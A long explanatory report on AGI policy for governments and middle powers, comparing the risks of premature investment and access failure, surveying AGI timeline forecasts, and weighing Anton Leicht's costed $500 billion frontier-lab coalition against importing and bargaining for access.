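# Investing too early or losing access: how governments can get AGI policy wrong

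## The decision a government faces and the two ways it can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, from drafting contracts to designing experiments. A government that expects AGI has to decide how much to spend preparing for it, what to spend the money on, and how soon. Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and a few think it may already be here. If the government commits early, it may pay for machines that turn out not to be needed. If it waits, its banks, hospitals and armed forces may come to depend on AI that a foreign company owns and a foreign government can restrict.

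Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them are mostly American, with Chinese firms close behind. Compute is the chips, data centres and power behind these models. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for as long as anyone uses it. The two need different facilities. According to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, frontier training needs enormous, power-hungry clusters with fast links between the chips. Inference that has to answer quickly needs capacity spread across regions, and secret work needs sites with no outside connection. A government that orders a data centre before deciding which of these uses it is for can easily get the wrong kind.

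A middle power is a country with significant economic weight but no frontier AI developer. Most advanced economies outside the United States and China fit this description, and the European Union is often treated as a middle power too. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep using and controlling without another state's permission. Few projects are fully sovereign. Japan's Noetra, a venture with funding from 44 companies and organisations, is developing Japanese models for robots and factories, but it plans to train them on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. The hardware is therefore still subject to US jurisdiction, as the think tank Brookings observes in *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

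### Two ways to be wrong

Premature investment is a large commitment that a government makes before it knows the commitment is needed, and that loses much of its value if AGI comes later or in a different form than expected. Access failure means that a country cannot obtain critical AI capabilities on acceptable terms when it needs them. A supplier can cause this by refusing outright, as Anthropic in effect did when a US directive of June 2026 led it to suspend two models, but also by charging a ruinous price or imposing political conditions.

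Negele and colleagues describe both dangers. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and power plants might seem essential today but prove wasteful if the technology changes direction. Yet the EU may get only a few "shots" at the right policy, with little time to correct a bad one.

| | AGI-level AI becomes critical soon | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit early** | The country has capacity when it needs it, if it chose the right kind. It loses whatever else the money would have bought. Few people complain. | Premature investment. The country loses much of its outlay. Auditors, journalists and the opposition notice within a few years. |
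| **Wait** | Access failure, if foreign suppliers refuse, ration or overcharge. The country loses growth, security and bargaining power. Companies and armed forces notice first, and late. | The country keeps its money and its options. It loses some skills and experience that early projects would have given it. Hardly anyone notices. |

"Soon" in the table means before a government could respond if it waited until the need was clear. Responding can take years. The British government announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware in June 2026, and the supercomputer in its package is due in 2030, according to *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (Stan, 2026). If a country could build such a supercomputer in three months, it would have much less reason to commit early.

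A country that waits does not necessarily lose access. If foreign suppliers keep selling at a fair price, it gets the AI and saves the money it would have spent on investing early, which is the best outcome in the table. A country that invests early can still suffer both failures at once if it buys a large stock of chips suited to last year's methods and then cannot obtain the model its army wants.

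The two failures also differ in how visible they are. A half-empty data centre is easy to see, and its cost appears in the accounts. The companies that a country never started because it lacked good AI are much harder to see, and that loss shows up only years later, in growth figures with many other possible causes. This difference probably pushes finance ministries towards waiting. But politicians also get credit for announcing projects long before anything is built, and Brookings criticises a European tendency "to confuse announcements and regulation with capability". A sudden loss of access in a crisis would also be visible, and one RAND team, thinking more about regulation than budgets, judges failure to prepare the more conspicuous of the two errors.

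### Why nobody can look up the date

The choice would be easy if someone knew when AGI was coming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing forecasts for RAND, an American research organisation. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) when they expected AGI, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their answers appear below beside the main figures from the RAND review.

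| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | An AI meets the site's own criteria for AGI | About 2033 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 |
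| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Some leaders of frontier laboratories, early 2026 | AGI, as each of them defines it | One to four years away |

The median expert on the panel gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. The middle estimate of 2050 applies only if it does, and even then the experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

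Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers 69 years apart to two questions that sound nearly alike. In principle, a machine that outperforms people at every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time businesses need to install such machines and partly to question wording, while Negele and colleagues consider the researchers' answers inconsistent. The two teams also disagree about how hard the Metaculus test is. Negele's team calls it relatively demanding because it includes robotics, while Sarma's team calls it a lower bar than many common definitions.

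Negele and colleagues sort the definitions into four milestones, which AI might plausibly pass in this order:

1. AI matches people at AI research itself.
2. It matches them at the parts of science that need no hands.
3. It can do all cognitive work, including the kind that depends on knowledge nobody has written down.
4. It can do physical work as well.

Someone who uses "AGI" to mean the first of these will predict a much earlier date than someone who uses it to mean the last, even if they agree about everything that will happen in between.

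A capability can also exist for some time before it has large effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system first exists (probably inside the company that made it), when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it changes productivity or the balance of military power. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may be a poor guide. But a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Different ministries therefore face different deadlines. A labour ministry probably has more time than an agency that defends against cyberattacks, which has to worry about what a model can do on the day it exists, and dangerous abilities may well come before AGI.

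Even with all of this settled, people looking at the same evidence would still disagree, because no forecaster has a record to judge. AGI is a single event, and there is no general agreement that it has happened. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of amateurs, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The same line of research found, on limited data, that predictions tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were made. The 2023 survey and the experts on the 2026 panel both put AGI 24 years away, within that range, though this may be coincidence because the groups and definitions differ.

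The laboratory leaders see unreleased models first, and they were comparatively good at anticipating past jumps in capability. They also raise money on the strength of their predictions. One review that Negele and colleagues rely on treats them as optimistic, perhaps by several years rather than decades. There is some evidence that other forecasters underestimate progress. The spring 2026 panel also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to finish with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

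Individual forecasters revise their AGI forecasts both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. In 2026 he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecasts earlier, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). A government that had tied a building programme to Kokotajlo's dates would have had to delay it and then speed it up within about a year.

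Sarma and colleagues consider specific dates for AGI unreliable, but they regard the overall trend as a robust signal. Over five years, estimates from surveys, prediction markets and models have all shifted from mid-century towards the near term. Negele and colleagues consider 2030 to 2040 a plausible window, with some chance of an earlier arrival. Several of these dates fall within the working life of a power station or data centre that a government might approve now, but none is reliable enough to be the sole reason for approving one.

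### The sums

Private companies have already decided to invest. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Together they could spend as much as $828 billion, compared with roughly $1 trillion for American defence, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the first four companies' combined spending guidance rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 and $740 billion in October.

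National programmes are much larger. The EU's largest is its plan for about seven "AI gigafactories", computing sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each. The July 2026 call for tenders offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money, with another €20 billion projected from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) counts only about €1 billion of the public money as a firm EU commitment, which member states are expected to match. Any further EU money depends on the Union's next long-term budget. Britain followed the hardware plan in October with a package that includes help for domestic AI companies to grow, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

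At $828 billion a year, the five American companies spend the equivalent of the EU's €10 billion in about five days and of the British hardware plan's £1.1 billion in less than one. Between January and October, four companies increased their planned spending by more than twice the €30 billion that the EU hopes to raise.

The capital budgets in these ratios cover everything the companies build, and much of the AI capacity they fund serves customers around the world, whereas a middle power needs only enough for itself. The comparison therefore shows that a middle power can't race the companies on equal terms, but not how much spending would be enough. Brookings thinks national projects "in the low billions" are unlikely to change the strategic balance. It estimates that a credible joint effort by middle powers, confined to robotics and industrial AI, would cost several hundred billion dollars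 over several years, and concedes that the most plausible European and national funds run to tens of billions.

### Makers and takers

Negele and colleagues imagine a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the growth of many economies depends on systems that others control. The United States and China are the likely makers. They host the leading developers, so neither has to get its models from abroad, and their governments can influence which other countries get access.

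The United States and China could still fail in either way. In the United States, shareholders would bear the first losses from premature investment. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concern about AI spending. Four of the five big spenders had just reported a quarter in which capital investment exceeded the cash from their operations. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that a slump among these companies would spread to the rest of the economy, which would make it the government's problem. China risks losing access to chips. In 2025 Washington required a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip, and later reversed the requirement. American firms also depend on foreign suppliers, since they cannot do without lithography machines, memory and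 materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

Middle powers have to buy, bargain or build. Buying means paying a foreign company to use its models, or running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. To bargain, a country needs something the model makers want. Europe has ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, though Negele and colleagues question how much influence this gives it. Building is slower and has had mixed results so far. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. Eight is a lot for a country of its size, but the Korean models still fall short of the best American and Chinese ones. Most middle powers will end up doing some of each, and the advice they get differs mainly over which to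 pay for first.

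## The case for building early and at full scale

The most expensive thing a middle power can be advised to do is build its own frontier developer immediately, on the scale of an American one. Anton Leicht's June 2026 essay *The Moonshot* sets out in detail what that would take, including the cost, which ministers usually leave out when they discuss the idea. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He does not think governments should start yet, because he would rather they bargained for access. He expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others to take it as a reductio ad absurdum showing that the project could never work.

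### The argument

The case has three premises:

1. Frontier AI becomes decisive. The best systems give their owners such an economic and military lead that everyone else is at their mercy.
2. Nobody can bind a foreign supplier to keep supplying.
3. Entering late costs more than entering now.

If all three hold, a country that wants to be safe must own a frontier developer, and must start soon.

Leicht explained the first premise in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast on AI. He argued that a lead of a few months is worth little while a new material takes two years to reach production, but that the same lead compounds as factories automate and products improve faster. For the second premise, he cites the June 2026 US order that shut off Anthropic's Fable model. The US government was worried about cybersecurity at home and, in his view, hardly considered its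 allies. He concludes that neither contracts nor economic self-interest will restrain such a government.

Critics, including Leicht himself, dispute the premises more than the logic. Models a few months behind the frontier may be good enough, deals with the United States may hold, or a new technique may let latecomers catch up. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026) sort possible futures into four types by the speed of progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. Leicht's argument fits only "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large. Even there, they think some countries would do better to make themselves indispensable to the American supply chain than to build a laboratory.

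The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that middle powers could actually pull the project off. Most of Leicht's essay is about this.

### Who would build it

Leicht begins with a coalition because no middle power could pay for the project or withstand American pressure alone. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could form one at short notice. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, but he doubts they would accept, since all three still have reason to prefer dealing with Washington on their own. Other countries could contribute money in return for access on slightly worse terms and without full votes. Members would commit most of their money, staff and computing at the start, and could not take these back if they left.

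The coalition would fund a company that copies the structure of an American laboratory, since no other structure has produced a frontier model. The company would absorb teams from existing firms such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but not their brands or management. Leicht thinks top researchers consider these firms failures and would not join a company that seemed to continue them. Each government would appoint a "czar" of roughly ministerial rank, with a technically skilled staff, to handle all communication with the company. The czars are meant to keep officials out of the research and warn the company when it is about to cross a political line.

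Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is the model for ownership. The public would own the laboratory and bear the early risk. If the project succeeded, treasuries could later sell some of their shares. Rules against selling early would help hold the coalition together. Leicht calls the result "a volatile, overconcentrated sovereign wealth fund", but still considers it better than spending the money with nothing to show for it.

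### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht puts the total at roughly $500 billion over four years. The separate costs in his essay add up to nearly the same figure.

| Item | Cost over four years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, needing 5 to 6 gigawatts |
| Political protection | $80 billion | Electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, dividends for people the project harms |
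| Staff | $65 billion | 7 founders, about 150 senior researchers, about 3,000 technical staff, and compensation for shares they give up |
| Existing companies | $25 billion | Roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector |
| Temporary computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and requisitioned public supercomputers until the new data centres open |
| Power | $13 billion | $10 billion for grids and generation, $3 billion for running costs |
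| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Coding agents for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** | |

Chips and the buildings that house them make up more than half of the cost. Leicht bases the number of chips, three million, on the planned build-out of one major American laboratory, assuming that the project would run fewer models for customers but do more research. That is over a hundred times as many as Japan's Noetra plans to use. The price is $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip, more than the big American companies pay, because the coalition would be inexperienced and buying in a tight market. Leicht dismisses the few million dollars often quoted as the cost of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 because, even if correct, that figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, later stages of training, and the coding agents that now do much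 of a laboratory's work.

The project would spend about $125 billion a year, less than Meta plans to spend in 2026. That comparison makes the sum look less absurd, but Meta can fund its spending from advertising profits.

Staff costs are high, averaging $3.3 million a year for each of the 3,000 technical staff, because the company couldn't offer shares that might soon be worth a fortune. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost between $3 billion and $5 billion over four years. The difference is small beside the cost of the chips, and he warns that his computing figures could be far off and claims only the right order of magnitude. The $25 billion he sets aside for buying half the sector is already out of date. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, according to *Artificial intelligence,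 the EU risks being colonized* (O'Sullivan, 2026), so buying that one company would use up most or all of the money.

The total also covers only the cost of entry. Leicht expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening, and a true frontier model perhaps two years after launch if things go well. He thinks that model would help for about three months before the company had to compete with American firms that are much better at selling software. The coalition's governments would be the first customers and might also have to push their own industries towards the project's models, which would harm those industries if the models were worse. After that, he expects governments to keep subsidising the company, as they would a defence contractor, until exports bring in revenue, if they ever do.

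### The price of waiting

Leicht put a figure on the third premise in the 80,000 Hours interview rather than in the essay, saying that the price would rise by at least $100 billion if governments took six months to authorise the money. Reed (2026), who conducted the interview on 19 June, summarises this as about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Leicht also described a steeper rise, in which the project might need $1 trillion by the time governments had agreed on $600 billion. At Reed's rate, the price reaches about $600 billion in December 2026.

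He gives three reasons. American companies will have taken more of the available chips. The leading laboratories will be further ahead and less willing to sell their best coding agents to a competitor. Washington will better understand what the project threatens and be more likely to retaliate. Retaliation affects the chance of success more than the cost, and extra money would do little to prevent it. The $100 billion is therefore best read as a judgement, expressed in dollars, about how fast the opportunity is closing. The essay adds a reason unrelated to price. Researchers who change jobs carry techniques from one laboratory to the next, but this becomes less useful as laboratories compartmentalise their work.

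An EU envoy said in November 2026 that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Winter-Levy warns that countries that wait for complete clarity may be too late, and cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both investments paid off, but these examples don't show how often such bets succeed.

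### Where the project could break

American pressure is the most obvious danger. Leicht expects Washington to approach members one at a time, perhaps offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls if it stays out. Committing money that members cannot recover makes leaving expensive, but probably also makes joining harder. The countries least likely to join are also among the most useful. South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and Japan makes chip-manufacturing equipment. When Leicht told 80,000 Hours that $500 billion was affordable, he was including both countries and Britain.

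Nearly all the chips would have to come from Nvidia, whose exports the US government can stop. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a block on chip sales by restricting supplies that American chipmakers need, above all ASML's lithography machines. The coalition would also direct the threat at Nvidia, hoping the company would lobby for the project. He calls this "a highly risky bet" because it uses up bargaining power that the coalition could otherwise use to seek access to American models.

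The shield is also hard to reconcile with the second premise. If economic interdependence cannot stop Washington from cutting off models, it is not obvious why it would stop Washington from cutting off chips. Leicht replies that chips are less directly dangerous than models, that Nvidia has more influence with the administration than Anthropic does, and that American officials would probably not take the project seriously enough to stop it early. The last point requires the coalition to look credible to treasuries and top researchers but harmless to Washington. Leicht also concedes that no AI policy would protect Europe if the United States responded with tariffs or withheld intelligence on Ukraine.

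Talent looks easier to obtain. *The Moonshot* relies on hiring people from American laboratories, partly for the unpublished methods they know. Leicht calls this a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. Many of those people have ties elsewhere. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* (2025), on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people who already work in California, so it measures how many might be persuaded to move rather than how many are available. The new staff would also need coding agents, and the best are American. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones. He hopes another laboratory will sell the project access to its agents, and that the project can soon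 replace them with its own.

He regards voters as the greatest uncertainty. The project would take years, and in that time AI would become less popular and the fear that started the project would fade. Voters who are afraid of frontier AI would be paying to build more of it. The $80 billion for political protection is, in his words, effectively "a package of bribes", though it is small compared with what the same governments spent on the pandemic and the energy crisis. It is unclear how much goodwill the money would buy.

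In an earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warned countries against building their own models at all costs and advised them to combine home-grown models below the frontier with varied import deals. He expects the project never to happen, but he told 80,000 Hours that he would back it if there were both real political will and proof that bargaining had failed, for example if Washington blocked deals in which allies host data centres in return for models, or stopped sending chips even to those data centres.

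### Cheaper ways to build

A natural compromise is a fast follower, a developer that reproduces frontier results some months later, usually at lower cost. Leicht argues that this fails whether or not Washington restricts access to the frontier. If it does, followers can no longer see what they are meant to copy, and being second would not help anyway. If it doesn't, importing is cheaper. The argument is weaker than it looks, because access can also be open most of the time and fail suddenly, as it did in June 2026, when Washington imposed restrictions that it later lifted. A domestic model some months old could keep hospitals and ministries running through such an interruption. Leicht grants that followers offer secure models and weaken American bargaining power a little. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, without a grand coalition.

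In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers form the coalition but first use it to bargain. They would pool ASML's machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise, and demand access to American models in return. Washington could still pick off members one by one, as it could under Leicht's proposal, but they would lose far less if the plan failed. If the coalition held and bargaining still failed, the members could then build. guywj admits that ASML on its own has produced almost no leverage so far, because the United States can escalate in security, finance and trade. No one has tested whether several such assets together would produce more.

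Suppose the coalition bargains for a year before deciding whether to launch the project, instead of launching at once. By Leicht's estimate, a launch after that delay would cost $700 billion instead of $500 billion. Bargaining first is then cheaper on average if it has more than a 29 per cent chance of making the project unnecessary. If the later launch would cost $1 trillion, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that a delayed project would work as well as an early one, and Leicht would not accept that.

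The OECD.AI article, a condensed version of the memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), is more optimistic about building and says much less about American resistance. Its economic argument compares training a model to writing a book, and inference to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, so countries gain by sharing that cost, and each can then print its own copies at home. Members could even train a model together without handing over sensitive data. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. France's high-performance computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on such methods. The article cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents for pooling resources.

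The two proposals differ greatly in scale. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* relies on existing and planned public machines, including Germany's Jupiter supercomputer with 24,000 processors and five European "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together they would have about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan, and the EU was still inviting bids for gigafactories in November 2026. The article cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design can make up for size, but Leicht cites Mistral as a firm that never got close to the frontier. Mistral's valuation suggests that a European developer can do well commercially without matching the best American models, so its commercial success doesn't settle whether design can make up for size.

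### Manhattan or Apollo

The United States already has frontier developers, so the argument there is about how far the state should direct and fund them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model. They estimate that Manhattan and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, which would be $100 billion today. Leicht's project would cost slightly more per year.

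Their objections to a Manhattan Project are partly political. Secrecy would concentrate power and feed public distrust, as nuclear energy's association with weapons did. Such a project might also start a race that depends on building power stations and data centres quickly, which China does well. Their deeper objection is to the first premise. They expect AGI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, whose benefits go to the country that applies them most widely, rather than a "wonder weapon" that wins just by existing.

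An Apollo-style programme would be public and civilian. It would help small businesses adopt AI, fund research that companies neglect, pay for safety work, shared data and new power stations, and pursue diplomacy with China. Chessen and Martell acknowledge that this may seem unrealistic while the administration is shrinking the federal government, and that narrower programmes can look cheaper. Anyone could check whether Apollo had met its goal, but a programme with seven broad aims would have no single point at which it had clearly succeeded. Money is also not the obvious shortage in American AI, since five companies plan to invest about $800 billion in 2026.

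A government would also have to decide whom to believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary US president. The participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for direct state support.

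The participants had to judge technical claims in both cases, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Their advice depended heavily on that judgement. Those who saw a first-mover advantage favoured acting aggressively, and fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to classified data.

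Exercises like this show how advisers reason under pressure but not which advice would have worked. Still, the problem they exposed would recur every year in a project like Leicht's, when the company asked its owners for more money. A government without its own technical evaluators would have to rely on the company's account of its progress. Hiring them would cost very little compared with the project, and they would be useful even if it never began.

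### What governments have started

No middle power appears to have adopted a project on Leicht's scale by early December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing with private money. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory has initial funding of more than €1 billion and is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years.

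The initiative resembles a coalition but has a tiny fraction of the budget. It would get 100 million processor-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary. If that is right, it would have the equivalent of about 11,400 processors running continuously, or 0.4 per cent of the chips in Leicht's plan. The laboratory is to study new designs, such as models of the physical world, instead of competing on the methods that American companies already use. Leicht considers such research a reasonable long shot within a wider portfolio, but no substitute for a frontier developer. He also thinks a rich American laboratory will probably be the first to find any new method that exists.

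Larger sums are going elsewhere. Nineteen EU countries plan to put over €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). The EU also plans a €50 billion fund for technology companies, but *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) points out that the fund depends on private money the EU cannot command. According to Gupta, the EU tends to meet its targets when it buys an asset itself or guarantees a market, and to miss them when it relies on private investors. If that pattern holds, it supports Leicht's view that treasuries would have to pay for most of a frontier project. Canada, which Leicht considers one of the likeliest founding members, has formed an AI alliance with Germany (Hogg, 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). Its wider policy combines domestic capacity with coalitions on particular issues (Council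 on Foreign Relations, 2026, *Canada's AI Playbook*).

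## The case for buying access and bargaining for it

Leicht himself advises middle powers to import frontier AI and spend their money on becoming hard to cut off. He made this case in *Import Imperatives* in February 2026, four months before he priced the alternative at $500 billion.

Leicht describes two mistakes. A government that assumes good AI will be available on the market, as most software has been, risks access failure. It could end up begging for AI at the last minute, on the supplier's terms. A government that understands how much frontier AI matters may instead conclude that it must build its own at any cost. This second mistake resembles premature investment, but better timing would not fix it. Leicht thinks the project would probably fail even if AGI arrived soon, because the most ambitious middle-power plans would only match the computing capacity that America had a year earlier.

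Leicht gives three reasons for a country to want AI as good as anyone else's. Companies with weaker systems may lose business to rivals with stronger ones. Public offices may be overwhelmed by AI-written filings, lawsuits and letters. Attackers will have nearly the best models, because they can steal them or get around their safeguards. These reasons do not settle whether a model some months old would be good enough. Leicht claims only that a country has a decent chance of needing the best AI, and that a responsible government should not give up access to it.

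Middle powers already import a lot of AI. Their citizens pay for subscriptions, and their companies run foreign open-weight models or connect their software to a developer's model and pay for each use. Leicht considers all these channels unreliable. Developers can't recall open-weight models that customers have downloaded, but they don't have to release new ones. The companies that sell subscriptions and connections are young and still change their prices and products often. He therefore wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the major developers. These would supply the state directly and set guarantees for the contracts that private companies sign.

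### Three ways supply can go wrong

The mildest risk is that the supplier raises prices or withholds the full-strength version of next year's model. Leicht's remedy is to make suppliers easy to replace. A bank or ministry needs software that feeds the model data, gives it instructions and checks its work. If the customer controls that software, it can switch models. Importers also do better with general-purpose chips, though developers may prefer to equip foreign data centres with chips they designed themselves, which tie the host to them.

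Being able to switch may also discourage political pressure, since restricting one model achieves little if its users can move to another, as an article in The Asset points out. But switching between American developers does not protect against a US order that covers all of them.

A more serious risk is rationing, which can happen without any hostility from the supplier. Every answer from a model uses computing power that the supplier could instead use to train its next model or serve customers at home. Suppliers may also hold back capacity to keep prices up, as oil exporters do. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic, short of chips, counted use between 1 p.m. and 7 p.m. GMT more heavily against its subscribers' limits. Those hours cover most of the European working afternoon. The people affected had ordinary subscriptions,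 so the episode doesn't show how a government with a negotiated contract would fare. Leicht doubts that a contract would help much, because a supplier can always claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. He recommends buying inference from several places at once, such as the Gulf, Norway and data centres at home. Enough domestic computing power would protect a country better, but it would be expensive.

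The worst case is an outright cut-off, which Leicht compares to Russia's use of energy exports. It would damage the exporting country's reputation and its companies for years, so he regards it as a last resort. As a precaution, he recommends that a country run its most sensitive security applications in its own high-security data centres, under contracts written for that purpose. It should also make sure that it or a close ally has a fast follower whose models could take over in an emergency. He suggests that Mistral could play this role for several European countries together.

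Leicht wants governments to state which of these risks each measure addresses. Interchangeable software does not protect against a cut-off, and a complete national supply chain is far too expensive a response to a price rise. He warns that a country that runs its whole economy on wartime infrastructure will be broke before the war comes. A public data centre full of Nvidia chips protects against rationing, but it protects against a cut-off only if the country also has a model it can keep running there.

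### Why a country cannot stockpile AI

A hosted model runs on the supplier's chips, which produce each answer when the customer asks for it. The customer cannot stockpile answers as an importer stockpiles oil, so it has no reserve if the chips stop. This is an advantage for Washington. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* recommends keeping the most advanced systems under "controlled, revocable access", which is possible because a hosted model, unlike exported machinery, stays under the seller's control.

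Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly hold reserves of advanced chips and keep open-weight models as a fallback. But chips are of little use without a good model, and a stored model does not improve while competitors and attackers move on to newer ones. Such a reserve can keep existing services running for a while, but it cannot replace continued access to frontier models.

### The trouble with national champions

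A fast follower that a government keeps as a reserve can easily become a national champion, a company that ministers promote as their answer to the American laboratories. Leicht thinks a modest frontier programme may be the most dangerous position of all. A government that has ignored AI can change course sharply after a shock, whereas one that has put a couple of hundred million into a laboratory gets encouraging progress reports. When something alarming happens abroad, ministers can answer that the laboratory is working on it. Admitting that the money was wasted would embarrass them and look like a betrayal of local innovators, so they give the laboratory another year. By the time the money runs out, it is too late to do anything else.

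Protection does further damage. To keep its champion in business, a government may burden foreign products with rules, offer tax breaks for domestic ones, or require public offices to buy them. Leicht says French officials begin meetings by struggling with a French video-call program, then give up and use the telephone. Gaia-X, a European project for shared data and cloud infrastructure, is stronger evidence than this anecdote. According to Brookings, it spent years on standards and pilot schemes, with little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

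Leicht would still give such firms limited support, on equal terms and never at the expense of imports, and would stop if they kept losing money. Those conditions are hard to reconcile with using one of the firms as a reserve. A reserve is most valuable in a crisis that may never come, so ordinary customers have no reason to pay for it in a normal year. If governments pay instead, they will be tempted to protect the firm as a national champion. Sharing the cost among allies, as Leicht proposes for Mistral, would reduce what each government pays but wouldn't remove that temptation. A narrower contract might help, in which a government pays a company to keep a model ready for hospitals and ministries and tests the switchover every year, without anyone promising to reach the frontier.

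### What a middle power can bargain with

The best-known source of leverage is the chip supply chain, where some equipment and materials come from a single supplier, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. ASML is the clearest case, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which has been operating since 1987, also holds a critical position. Few countries have anything comparable, and a government can't create it quickly.

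Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British foreign-policy institute, adds that nobody knows which companies will hold such positions in the 2030s. A country can also lose future leverage through a sale without realizing it. When Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, people in Britain saw the deal as a vote of confidence. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block such takeovers.

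Advanced manufacturing is a broader asset. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if an AI system designs a medicine, someone still has to test it and build a plant to make it, and robots and weapons need factories too. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this work, and American developers want partners with industrial data and experience.

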